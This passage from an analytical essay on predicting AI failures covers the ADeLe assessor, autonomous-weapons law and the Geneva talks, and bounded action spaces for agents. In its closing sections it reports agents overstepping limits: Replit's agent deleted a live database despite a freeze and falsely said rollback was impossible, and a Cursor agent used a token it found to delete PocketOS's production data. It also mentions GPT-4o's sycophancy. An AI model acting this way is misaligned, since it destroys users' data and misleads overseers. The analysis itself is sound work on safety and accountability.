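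The envelope gives someone deciding whether to deploy a system a rule about which uses to allow, rather than a single yes or no. Unlike the operational design domain of Uber's test car, which recorded where the company intended the car to work, an envelope has to be based on evidence about where a system does work, and building one requires a predictor.

### How ADeLe works

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to build such a predictor for language models in their preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They called their method ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels". The journal *Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

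The obvious alternative is to rely on people's sense of what a model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) review several studies of this in a supplement to the *Nature* version. In one, people predicted the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 only slightly better than chance. In another, people who had used a model tended to overestimate how well it would do.

The ADeLe team began by writing 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover kinds of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". Roughly, a question is at level 3 if you would need a group of 1,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one could answer it. The team also recorded how hard each answer is to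 guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

In a well-known puzzle, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for understanding minds, but it is level 0 for working with numbers.

The researchers then collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, making almost 290,000 ratings. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

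Next, 15 language models answered the questions. For each model and scale, the researchers plotted the success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 still gets half of the level 4 questions wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

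The model's ratings on all 18 abilities make up its ability profile. Unlike an average score, the profile should stay much the same when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. One small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easy half of a mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on the hard half. The ratings suggest that the scores differ because the hard half contains many more questions at or above the model's level. Someone could still cite either score as proof of how well the model reasons.

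### Comparing abilities with demands

The preprint illustrates prediction with a system that has only four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question that demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0).

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of meeting this demand | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

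The system should fail because its second ability is two levels too low. The comparison also explains the failure and suggests two remedies, either improving that ability or asking an easier question.

The last row uses a formula from the *Nature* supplement, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the ability minus the demand. The supplement then combines the chances into one prediction, and one version takes their geometric mean. Without its extra term for guessing, that version gives (0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88)^(1/4), or about 52%. The three high chances offset the low one, so the prediction is slightly better than even odds on a question the system is supposed to fail.

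The researchers' main predictor is an assessor, a separate model that learns from past results how the demands combine instead of using a formula fixed in advance. They trained one for each of the 15 language models. Each assessor takes a question's 18 demands and guessing number and gives the probability that the language model will answer correctly. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the results of many simple decision trees. Once the ratings and the language model's past answers are available, training one takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

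### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The team compared this assessor with two others that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings. One converted the words into numbers that reflect their meaning and fed those numbers to another random forest. The other was a small Llama model that the researchers retrained to predict success. The retraining took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model being assessed.

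The researchers tested all three assessors in increasingly unfamiliar conditions. In the easiest test, the questions were new but came from the same tasks as the training questions. They then held back whole tasks from training, and finally whole benchmarks.

They scored discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is how well an assessor separates successes from failures, and its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the language model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

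Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual success rates. If an assessor gives each of 100 questions an 80% chance of being answered correctly and the model answers 76 correctly, the gap is 0.04. The calibration error is the average of such gaps across groups of predictions. An assessor that gave every question the model's average success rate could have almost no calibration error and still be useless for identifying which questions the model is more likely to answer correctly.

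The table gives the preprint's averages, in which more accurate language models count for more. Each cell shows AUROC, then calibration error.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.04 |
| Word meanings | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.11 |
| Retrained Llama | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.12 |

The *Nature* supplement gives almost identical AUROC figures for the demand ratings (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747). Its calibration errors are 0.024 for new tasks and 0.038 for new benchmarks, although two captions seem to swap the labels for these conditions.

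On familiar tasks, the retrained Llama ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did. The ratings gained an advantage as conditions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the assessor that used word meanings did slightly worse than guessing. Like the delivery robot that learned to follow the crowd, it had learned patterns that no longer predicted success.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This number seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, 0.882. An AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions, and GPT-4o's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.826.

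The assessors did worse on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Calibration for o1 stayed very good, with an error of 0.015. So the assessor could still predict roughly how often o1 would fail on new benchmarks, but it was much worse at predicting which questions o1 would get wrong.

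The researchers suggest that the 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and include too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. Some errors may also be impossible to predict from the ratings, because many models can give different answers to the same question, and two wordings of a question may get identical ratings but different answers.

### How much the 18 scales add

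A much simpler method worked nearly as well. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, without any of the scales, and trained an assessor on that single number. On new benchmarks it reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the full set of ratings, and it did slightly better than the full set for two of the DeepSeek models. Its calibration was worse, with an average error of 0.09, and a single overall rating doesn't indicate which ability fell short.

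Another test predicted success using only how unusual a question was, how long it would take and how hard its answer was to guess. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on new benchmarks. Success on existing benchmarks is therefore partly predictable from the form of the questions, which may be quite different in real work.

The method also worked with raters other than GPT-4o. AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74 when a DeepSeek model rated the questions and 0.71 when a small Llama model did.

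### An envelope for GPT-4o

The supplement's calibration charts can be used to sketch a validity envelope for GPT-4o, which answered 71% of all the questions correctly. On familiar tasks, the assessor gave it at least a 90% chance of success on 5,615 of the 16,108 questions, or 35%. Since these predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, someone who used GPT-4o only for those questions could expect more than 90% of its answers to be correct.

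GPT-4o answered about 11,500 questions correctly, so this rule would exclude more than half of its correct answers. A hospital might accept that, but a company sorting emails might not, and could choose a lower minimum.

The envelope is also less reliable in novel conditions. GPT-4o's calibration error rose from 0.014 on familiar tasks to 0.058 on new benchmarks. A deployer planning an unusual use should leave a wider margin or first collect some results from that use.

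### What the experiment leaves out

The newest models in the study were o1 and small versions of DeepSeek's R1, and newer models have since overtaken them. The o1 model already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and a stronger model would leave fewer failures for an assessor to learn from. The scales would also need new levels above 5. Microsoft's summary mentions gains by GPT-5, but it is not among the 15 models in the published tests.

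An assessor also applies only to the model version that produced its training data. If a provider updates the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the deployer has to collect new results before relying on the old profile.

All the questions were text, and most had a definite right answer. By contrast, when an agent works for hours, each action changes the situation it faces next, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The benchmarks also contained few questions about people's beliefs and intentions, which matter in many jobs.

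For accountability, the biggest gap is that the assessor predicts success, not harm. It treats a wrong answer to a history question the same as a wrong dose of medicine. A model can also do damage while completing a task, or succeed at something it should have refused to do. As with the clean tests of chatbots, a good average is little guide to rare but serious failures.

### Measuring tendencies

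Some harmful behaviour has little to do with ability. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered users because of a tendency that its training had strengthened. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend ADeLe to such tendencies, which they call propensities.

More ability normally helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the $30 gamble is best. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would try for the $500. A model therefore succeeds only if its risk aversion falls within an "ideal band", which for this question runs from −3 to 1 on the researchers' scale.

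They model the chance of success as

*P* = *A* × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*a*(*h* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's propensity, and *l* and *h* are the low and high ends of the band. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first *σ* lowers the chance when the propensity is too weak, and the second does so when it is too strong. The number *a* sets how sharply the chance falls at the edges, and *A* adjusts the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. At each edge the chance is about 50%. If the upper end is infinitely high, too much is never a problem, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for abilities.

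The researchers tested four propensities in 12 language models: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. They used written instructions to push the models towards either extreme of each propensity, and in most cases the measured propensity closely followed the instructions.

Adding propensities improved prediction only a little. On six ordinary benchmarks, it raised AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the assessor, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. It brought no significant improvement on familiar benchmarks. The experiment did not test sycophancy or any seriously harmful tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave long agent tasks for later work, although they expect propensities to matter more there.

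### Predicting how coding agents will do

Other researchers have begun to predict whether agents will succeed, mostly on programming tasks. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They add the model's ability to the scaffold's, subtract the task's difficulty, and convert the result into a probability with the same function *σ*.

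Suppose the model's ability is 1, the scaffold's is 0.5 and the task's difficulty is 2. Adding the two abilities and subtracting the difficulty gives −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% chance of success. A better scaffold with an ability of 1.5 would raise the chance to 62% with the same model. A company that builds its own scaffold therefore shares responsibility for how often the agent fails and cannot rely on the model's test results alone.

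Ge and colleagues used this method on four programming benchmarks. It can predict results for new tasks and new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds, and its predictions were significantly better than those based on average success rates. But it cannot make predictions for a model or scaffold missing from its data. It also uses the task's correct solution and the tests that check it to estimate difficulty. A benchmark's designer has both, but a company asking an agent to fix a new bug does not yet have a correct solution.

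Measuring an agent's overall success rate is easier. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) shows that 25 well-chosen programming tasks can predict an agent's success rate on a set of 500 to within 3.2 percentage points on average. Simply counting successes on 25 random tasks was off by 7 points. The short test works only if earlier agents' results have shown how difficult the tasks are.

A scale that depends on other agents' results can make a decision harder to account for later. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that its ability levels may shift when agents join or leave the comparison. If a company chose a system because it scored 4, a forum would need to know which other systems were in the comparison at the time. ADeLe avoids this by estimating each model's abilities from that model's results alone.

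### What a deployer should have foreseen

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a forum ask whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm. Under that test, ADeLe raises the standard for those who deploy language models, because its ratings and software are public and it has a shorter version with 6,179 questions. A company that gives a model work clearly beyond the model's abilities, and never checks them, can hardly argue that nobody could have predicted the harm.

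A predictor can also change which precautions are reasonable. Suppose a firm's AI system gives wrong answers 10% of the time, each mistake costs a customer $20, and having a person check an answer costs $3. The expected loss is $2 per answer, so under the Hand formula, which compares the expected harm with the cost of preventing it, the firm does not have to check.

Now suppose an assessor can pick out the riskiest fifth of the answers, of which 40% are wrong, while only 2.5% of the rest are. The overall error rate is still 10%, but the firm can now tell which answers are most likely to be wrong. The expected loss on a risky answer is 0.40 × $20 = $8, so failing to check those answers would be negligent, provided the assessor costs little. The expected loss on each of the other answers is only 50 cents, so the firm can leave them unchecked.

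The word "conceivable" could make the test unfair, because after almost any failure an expert can find some fact that would have predicted it. The formal definition of unpredictability suggests a limit, since it requires someone to specify the family of predictors and the budget. A forum could expect a hospital to spend more on prediction than a small shop, in keeping with Taddeo and colleagues' view that the duty of care should grow with the stakes. It could also require that the prediction method existed when the actor deployed the system, and that it had worked on cases its makers hadn't used to build it. The tests on new benchmarks provide that kind of evidence, but with an AUROC of 0.75, an actor could use the method properly and still fail to foresee a failure.

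Which harms are foreseeable also depends on what the assessor predicts. If it predicts a low chance of a correct answer, then a wrong answer is foreseeable, and so is the harm that naturally follows, such as a patient taking the wrong dose. But that prediction gives no warning that an agent will do something unrelated to its task.

A failure would be foreseeable even after a favourable prediction. A clinic that uses a model only where the assessor gives it a 95% chance of being right knows that about one answer in 20 will be wrong. The clinic has to defend its decision to accept that risk, as with Matthias's lung cancer program.

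## The proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in war, recommended new binding rules for autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A clinic can measure a diagnostic model's error rate and defend its decision to accept it, but the ICRC wants governments to deny armed forces that kind of choice when a weapon's effects are too hard to predict.

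After a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape and speed. It strikes when these measurements match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This definition includes weapons that don't need AI, such as landmines and ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

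The ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and banning the use of autonomous weapons against people. States could keep other autonomous weapons, but would have to limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which soldiers could use them. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

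### Why the laws of war need prediction

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, apply directly to attacks. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Under the rule on precautions, planners must do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

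All three require a judgement before the weapon strikes. A soldier with a rifle can judge a single target a moment before firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge when she switches it on. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), she must assess every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins, but if it began only when the sensors found a target, there might be no human in a position to judge it.

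An explanation afterwards comes too late to inform the judgement a commander has to make before using a weapon. A log might still show exactly why the weapon fired at a bus, which would help engineers correct the fault and investigators establish what happened.

Existing law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing". It has particular doubts about weapons that go on learning after launch, and about complex swarms whose behaviour people could predict only as a set of probabilities. This last doubt needs qualifying, because gunners also predict only the probabilities of where a shell will land. But they know from long experience how widely shells scatter, and people may lack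 comparable knowledge of how a swarm behaves in new conditions.

A ban would also weaken the excuse central to Matthias's argument, that nobody can answer for what nobody could predict. If the law forbade launching a weapon with unpredictable effects, a commander could be held responsible for the launch itself. A court would need to find only that she should have known the weapon was too unpredictable to use, not that she foresaw the particular strike.

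### A weapon that works as tested

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to patrol 400 square kilometres of farmland for 12 hours and destroy any tank it finds. In trials it recognised tanks almost perfectly. At 6 am the commander confirms that the villages there are empty. At 2 pm, shelling elsewhere drives families onto a road through the area, and their cars queue beside a parked tank. The drone correctly identifies the tank, fires, and kills people in the cars.

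The drone was technically predictable, but the effects of its actions were not. Better tank recognition would have made no difference. The commander needed to foresee where civilians would be eight hours later, and she could have made that easier by giving the drone a more limited task.

Suppose groups of civilians enter the farmland at an average rate of one per hour for every 1,000 square kilometres. The expected number of arrivals during a mission is then

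*N* = 0.001 × area × hours

and, if the arrivals are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*N*).

| Area (km²) | Duration | Expected arrivals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 hours | 4.8 | 99% |
| 400 | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 18% |
| 20 | 12 hours | 0.24 | 21% |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 0.01 | 1% |

Shortening the mission and shrinking the area multiply each other's effect. In a real war, people do not arrive independently of one another, because one bombardment can put thousands of them on the road at once. Even then, a short mission means the commander's information is never more than half an hour old.

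The drawback is that a drone confined to 20 square kilometres for half an hour may find no tanks. The army could cover the same ground for the same 12 hours with 480 short missions, and about as many civilians would arrive in total as during the single long mission. But if the commander checks for civilians before each launch and doesn't launch where she finds them, a group that arrives and stays would be in danger for an average of 15 minutes, until the next check, compared with an average of six hours under the long mission.

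Restricting the type of target removes a different uncertainty. A tank is a military objective by nature, wherever it is. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A commander who rules out buses does not have to predict who will be riding in them. Restricting target types would not have saved the families beside the tank. They needed a limit on the situations in which the drone could be used, such as keeping it away from roads that civilians might take. A cap on the number of strikes also matters, because a drone with ten missiles can make the same mistake ten times before anyone reviews the first strike.

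A timer and a map boundary that work separately from the drone's recognition software would limit its actions by disarming it after a set time or outside a set area. They would also work when the enemy jams the radio link and nobody can supervise the drone.

Armed forces already accept many such limits. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines because of their effect on civilians. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now loosening the limits on other autonomous weapons by using them against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

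### Whether soldiers need explanations

The ICRC's formula requires weapons to be both predictable and explainable. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) argues that explainability matters little for many current systems. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and a ship's missile defences react mainly to the speed and heading of approaching objects. Most such weapons use no AI, so there is no opaque model to explain. A soldier who knows when the weapon will and won't work can use it responsibly without being able to repair or design it.

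Some newer systems are opaque, but Wood doubts that explanations would help the people using them. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. A list made beforehand of everything that might influence the weapon would be either too long to use or incomplete. A supervisor who can intervene may have only seconds to do so, and the explanation may mislead her. Wood cites an image classifier that came with heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture it had relied on. For a picture of a dog, the map supporting the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

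He would rather soldiers train closely with a particular system until they can anticipate its behaviour, as handlers do with military animals. He fears that explanations could undermine this by leading armies to think anyone can operate the system after general training.

Wood makes a good case about soldiers in combat, but he accepts that explanations are useful to designers and to engineers investigating a fault. That concession matters because the ICRC is also concerned with the legal review that a state carries out before it adopts a weapon, when there is time to study how it works. Soldiers learn from long experience how a system behaves in familiar conditions, but in new conditions, knowing what the system responds to may be one of the few ways to predict its behavior. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and that their weapons do not learn during use, so his argument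 is less reassuring where either assumption fails.

### The case against a ban, and the replies

War is unpredictable whatever weapons people use, and human soldiers surprise their commanders too. Wood discusses Holland Michel's example of a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Nobody can say in advance exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into them, so we should ask whether we can predict what the system will do in a given situation.

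A commander needs to know which situations are likely to arise, as well as how the weapon will behave in them. It was predictable that the drone over the farmland would fire at a tank, but the commander did not foresee the cars. Tests can show how a weapon behaves in a given situation, and limits on how long and where it operates reduce the number of situations it can encounter. The confusion of war is therefore a reason to set tighter limits on a weapon that cannot reconsider its orders.

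Defining "sufficiently" is a harder problem. An ICRC speaker in SafeGround's *Stay In Command ICRC Perspective* (2025) said unpredictability is present in all autonomous weapons, so a ban on every unpredictable one would leave nothing to regulate. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) that he expected a debate over what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". States have still not agreed on how unpredictable a weapon must be to be banned.

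A single failure rate would not be much help, because a rate measured in a desert holds only for that desert. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation in Geneva made a more promising suggestion, that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment" that the law requires. A weapon would fail this standard if a commander who knows its test results still cannot estimate the likely harm to civilians.

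The laws of war already depend on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which people apply case by case. The ICRC (2019) also pointed out that industry standards for factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for predictability and operating limits. The comparison is imperfect because outside regulators often examine civilian aircraft and cars, whereas states review their own weapons, often in secret, and a vague word makes it easier for them to approve the weapons they want.

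Testing is also limited because an enemy wants the system to fail, a problem civilian engineers rarely face to the same degree. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, deception and unexpected interactions with enemy weapons among the dangers. Suppose a certain pattern of heat makes the drone mistake a lorry for a tank, and the pattern occurs by chance on one lorry in 10,000. Even a long series of tests might miss it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every lorry, raising the failure rate among those lorries from 0.01% to 100%.

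A weapon may be predictable enough to pass review and become unpredictable once the enemy has studied it, and no test result can rule this out. Limits can reduce the damage, because a short mission gives the enemy less time to exploit a weakness, and a cap on strikes means a successful trick works only a few times. This is the strongest practical reason for combining the ban with limits.

Some governments think the proposal is unnecessary. At a September 2026 meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI, that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that such weapons could significantly reduce harm. He accepted that humans must control them but wanted each state to decide how.

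The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and that it already forbids weapons with effects nobody can anticipate, so on this point a treaty would mainly make an existing duty explicit. The disagreement is over the additions, above all the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature. The possibility that autonomous weapons will spare civilians doesn't settle that dispute, because it depends on the weapons working as expected where armies actually use them. Leaving control to each state also produces many national interpretations that weaken the shared law, a problem Austria raised at the same meeting.

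### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met for 30 days in total to work out elements of a possible agreement on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The group worked by consensus, so any member could block the result.

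The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft of 18 December from the GGE on LAWS, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Its language on practical limits is weaker: states "should" restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through learning during use.

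By July 2026 the draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC welcomed this in its working paper, but objected that the draft no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature and did not prohibit weapons designed to target people.

On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations had complained that certain terms in the paragraph on understanding a weapon's effects had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. In den Bosch kept the terms, because many other delegations valued them, and added clarifications. He also replaced a duty to ensure that people understand these weapons with a duty to ensure that people can understand them,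 since actual understanding is hard to guarantee.

The group adopted its report the next day. According to In den Bosch, the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also regretted that the report left out some of the progress, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

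The adopted definition creates a new difficulty for prediction because it covers weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari describes a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, another component confirms it and a third attacks, with roles that change with the circumstances. It may be impossible to know beforehand which combination will form the weapon, so an army that has tested each component may never have tested the combination that fires.

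The report went to a November conference that reviews the whole Convention. Statements at the September meetings set out the main positions beforehand. Türkiye's statement is in another United Nations transcript.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a binding protocol on the basis of the agreed elements. More discussion without that aim would solve nothing. |
| China | Continue developing rules within the Convention, under a mandate acceptable to all. |
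| Russia | Continue discussions, but add no new prohibitions or restrictions. |
| Türkiye | The agreed text sets no new legal standards and should not lead to a binding agreement. |
| United Kingdom | Agree on a new mandate that builds on the report and has broad support. |

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed enough states in favour of binding rules to make up a clear majority of the 128 members. A majority was not enough, because the experts' report had recommended that the conference decide on future work by consensus.

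*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but according to ThePrint, In den Bosch had already called that deadline unrealistic in March. Each state still judges for itself, under existing law, whether a weapon is predictable enough to use.

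## A coding agent that deleted a live database: Replit in July 2025

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, deleted a company's live database. The user had repeatedly told it not to change anything, but nothing outside the model stopped it. Companies can place limits on AI agents similar to the limits on an armed drone's flying time and area, which work even when nobody can predict what the drone's software will recognise.

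### The deletion and the repairs

The agent was part of Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing what they want in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days using it to build an app for SaaStr's members. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any changes to live systems. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". By SaaStr's own account, he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters.

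Some database queries then returned no results, and the agent ran commands that erased 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its answer was probably a guess.

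The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". Press reports quoted this as an admission, but it is no more reliable as evidence than the claim about backups. An investigator would learn more from a log of the agent's commands and the empty results that came before them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The main cause was that Replit apps used one database both for testing and for live customer data. SaaStr says it had never imagined this arrangement and concedes that this may have been its own fault. Tom's Hardware reported Masad as saying that Replit had begun automatically separating test and live databases "to prevent this categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta version.

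Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, explains that the agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the live one. It can usually read live data, but only through a copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as removing a column, reach live data when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags any change that could delete data, lets the user test it on a copy, and applies it only after the user approves. This separation took time to reach all users. Some older apps copied from other apps still shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

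Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation on backups and made restoring easier. A user can now restore a backup of live data by typing "restore", and Replit's *Data recovery* says that restoring does not delete the data it replaces. Replit later added a planning-only mode. Its announcement, listed on PulseAugur, says the mode lets users discuss ideas with the agent without changing any code. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

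### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin's freeze was only a text instruction to the model. Training makes a model likely to follow such instructions, and repeating them may help, but the agent still had working access to the live database. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. The separate database protects live data even if the model ignores every instruction, because the agent's commands cannot change that data.

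*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) describes a general design for such limits. The model proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against its record of what the user has authorised before the action takes effect. The program can permit the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. The developer then no longer relies on the model to enforce the limit, much as software can keep a driving system off unsuitable roads even if the driver ignores a warning in the manual.

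Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that usually follows them will attempt fewer harmful actions. But a developer who relies on them is predicting that the agent will follow them, and that prediction may fail in new situations.

### What a limit can guarantee

Let *A* be an agent's bounded action space, the set of actions that something outside the model permits, and let *L*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does. Whatever the agent does, its action is one of those in *A*, so

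harm of one action ≤ max *L*(*a*), taken over every action *a* in *A*

This formula does not contain the probability of any action, so nobody has to estimate how often the agent will go wrong.

Suppose a shop's payment system allows its agent to make at most 20 refunds a day, each of no more than $50. The shop can then lose at most $1,000 a day through refunds, whether the agent misreads a complaint, falls for a fraudster's story or sends money to customers at random.

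Testing the agent could not give this assurance. Even after 30,000 trials without an oversized refund, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000 under the rule of three. The shop still has to test the cap, since the payment system's software can have bugs too. But checking that a short program rejects a $51 refund and a 21st refund is far easier than finding out how a language model will respond to every possible customer.

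A cap also makes the Hand formula easier to apply when the probability *P* is hard to estimate, because it limits *L*, the size of the loss. Even if the shop sets *P* at 1, the expected loss cannot exceed $1,000 a day.

The cap should apply to the shop's whole account, because 100 copies of the agent with separate allowances could lose up to $100,000 a day. Somebody also has to read the log. The cap gives the shop time to notice a problem, but even a single agent could lose $30,000 if nobody looks at the refunds for a month.

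Bounded action spaces take several forms, and developers often combine them.

| Form | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A billing agent can read invoices but has no means of changing them. | It may show one customer another's invoice. |
| Spending and rate caps | The shop's agent can make 20 refunds of up to $50 a day. | It may waste the full amount every day. |
| Reversible actions | Replit can restore a live database for seven days after a user removes it. | The user may notice too late. |
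| Separate test environments | Replit's agent experiments on a development database. | A mistake can reach live data when the user publishes. |
| Human approval | Replit asks the user before it changes the structure of live data. | The user may approve without reading. |

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

On 24 April 2026, nine months after the Replit incident, another coding agent deleted live data at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Several of these limits were missing or incomplete. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent came from the company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

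The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a version of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Deleting the volume, which held live data, took nine seconds and also made the backups stored with it unavailable.

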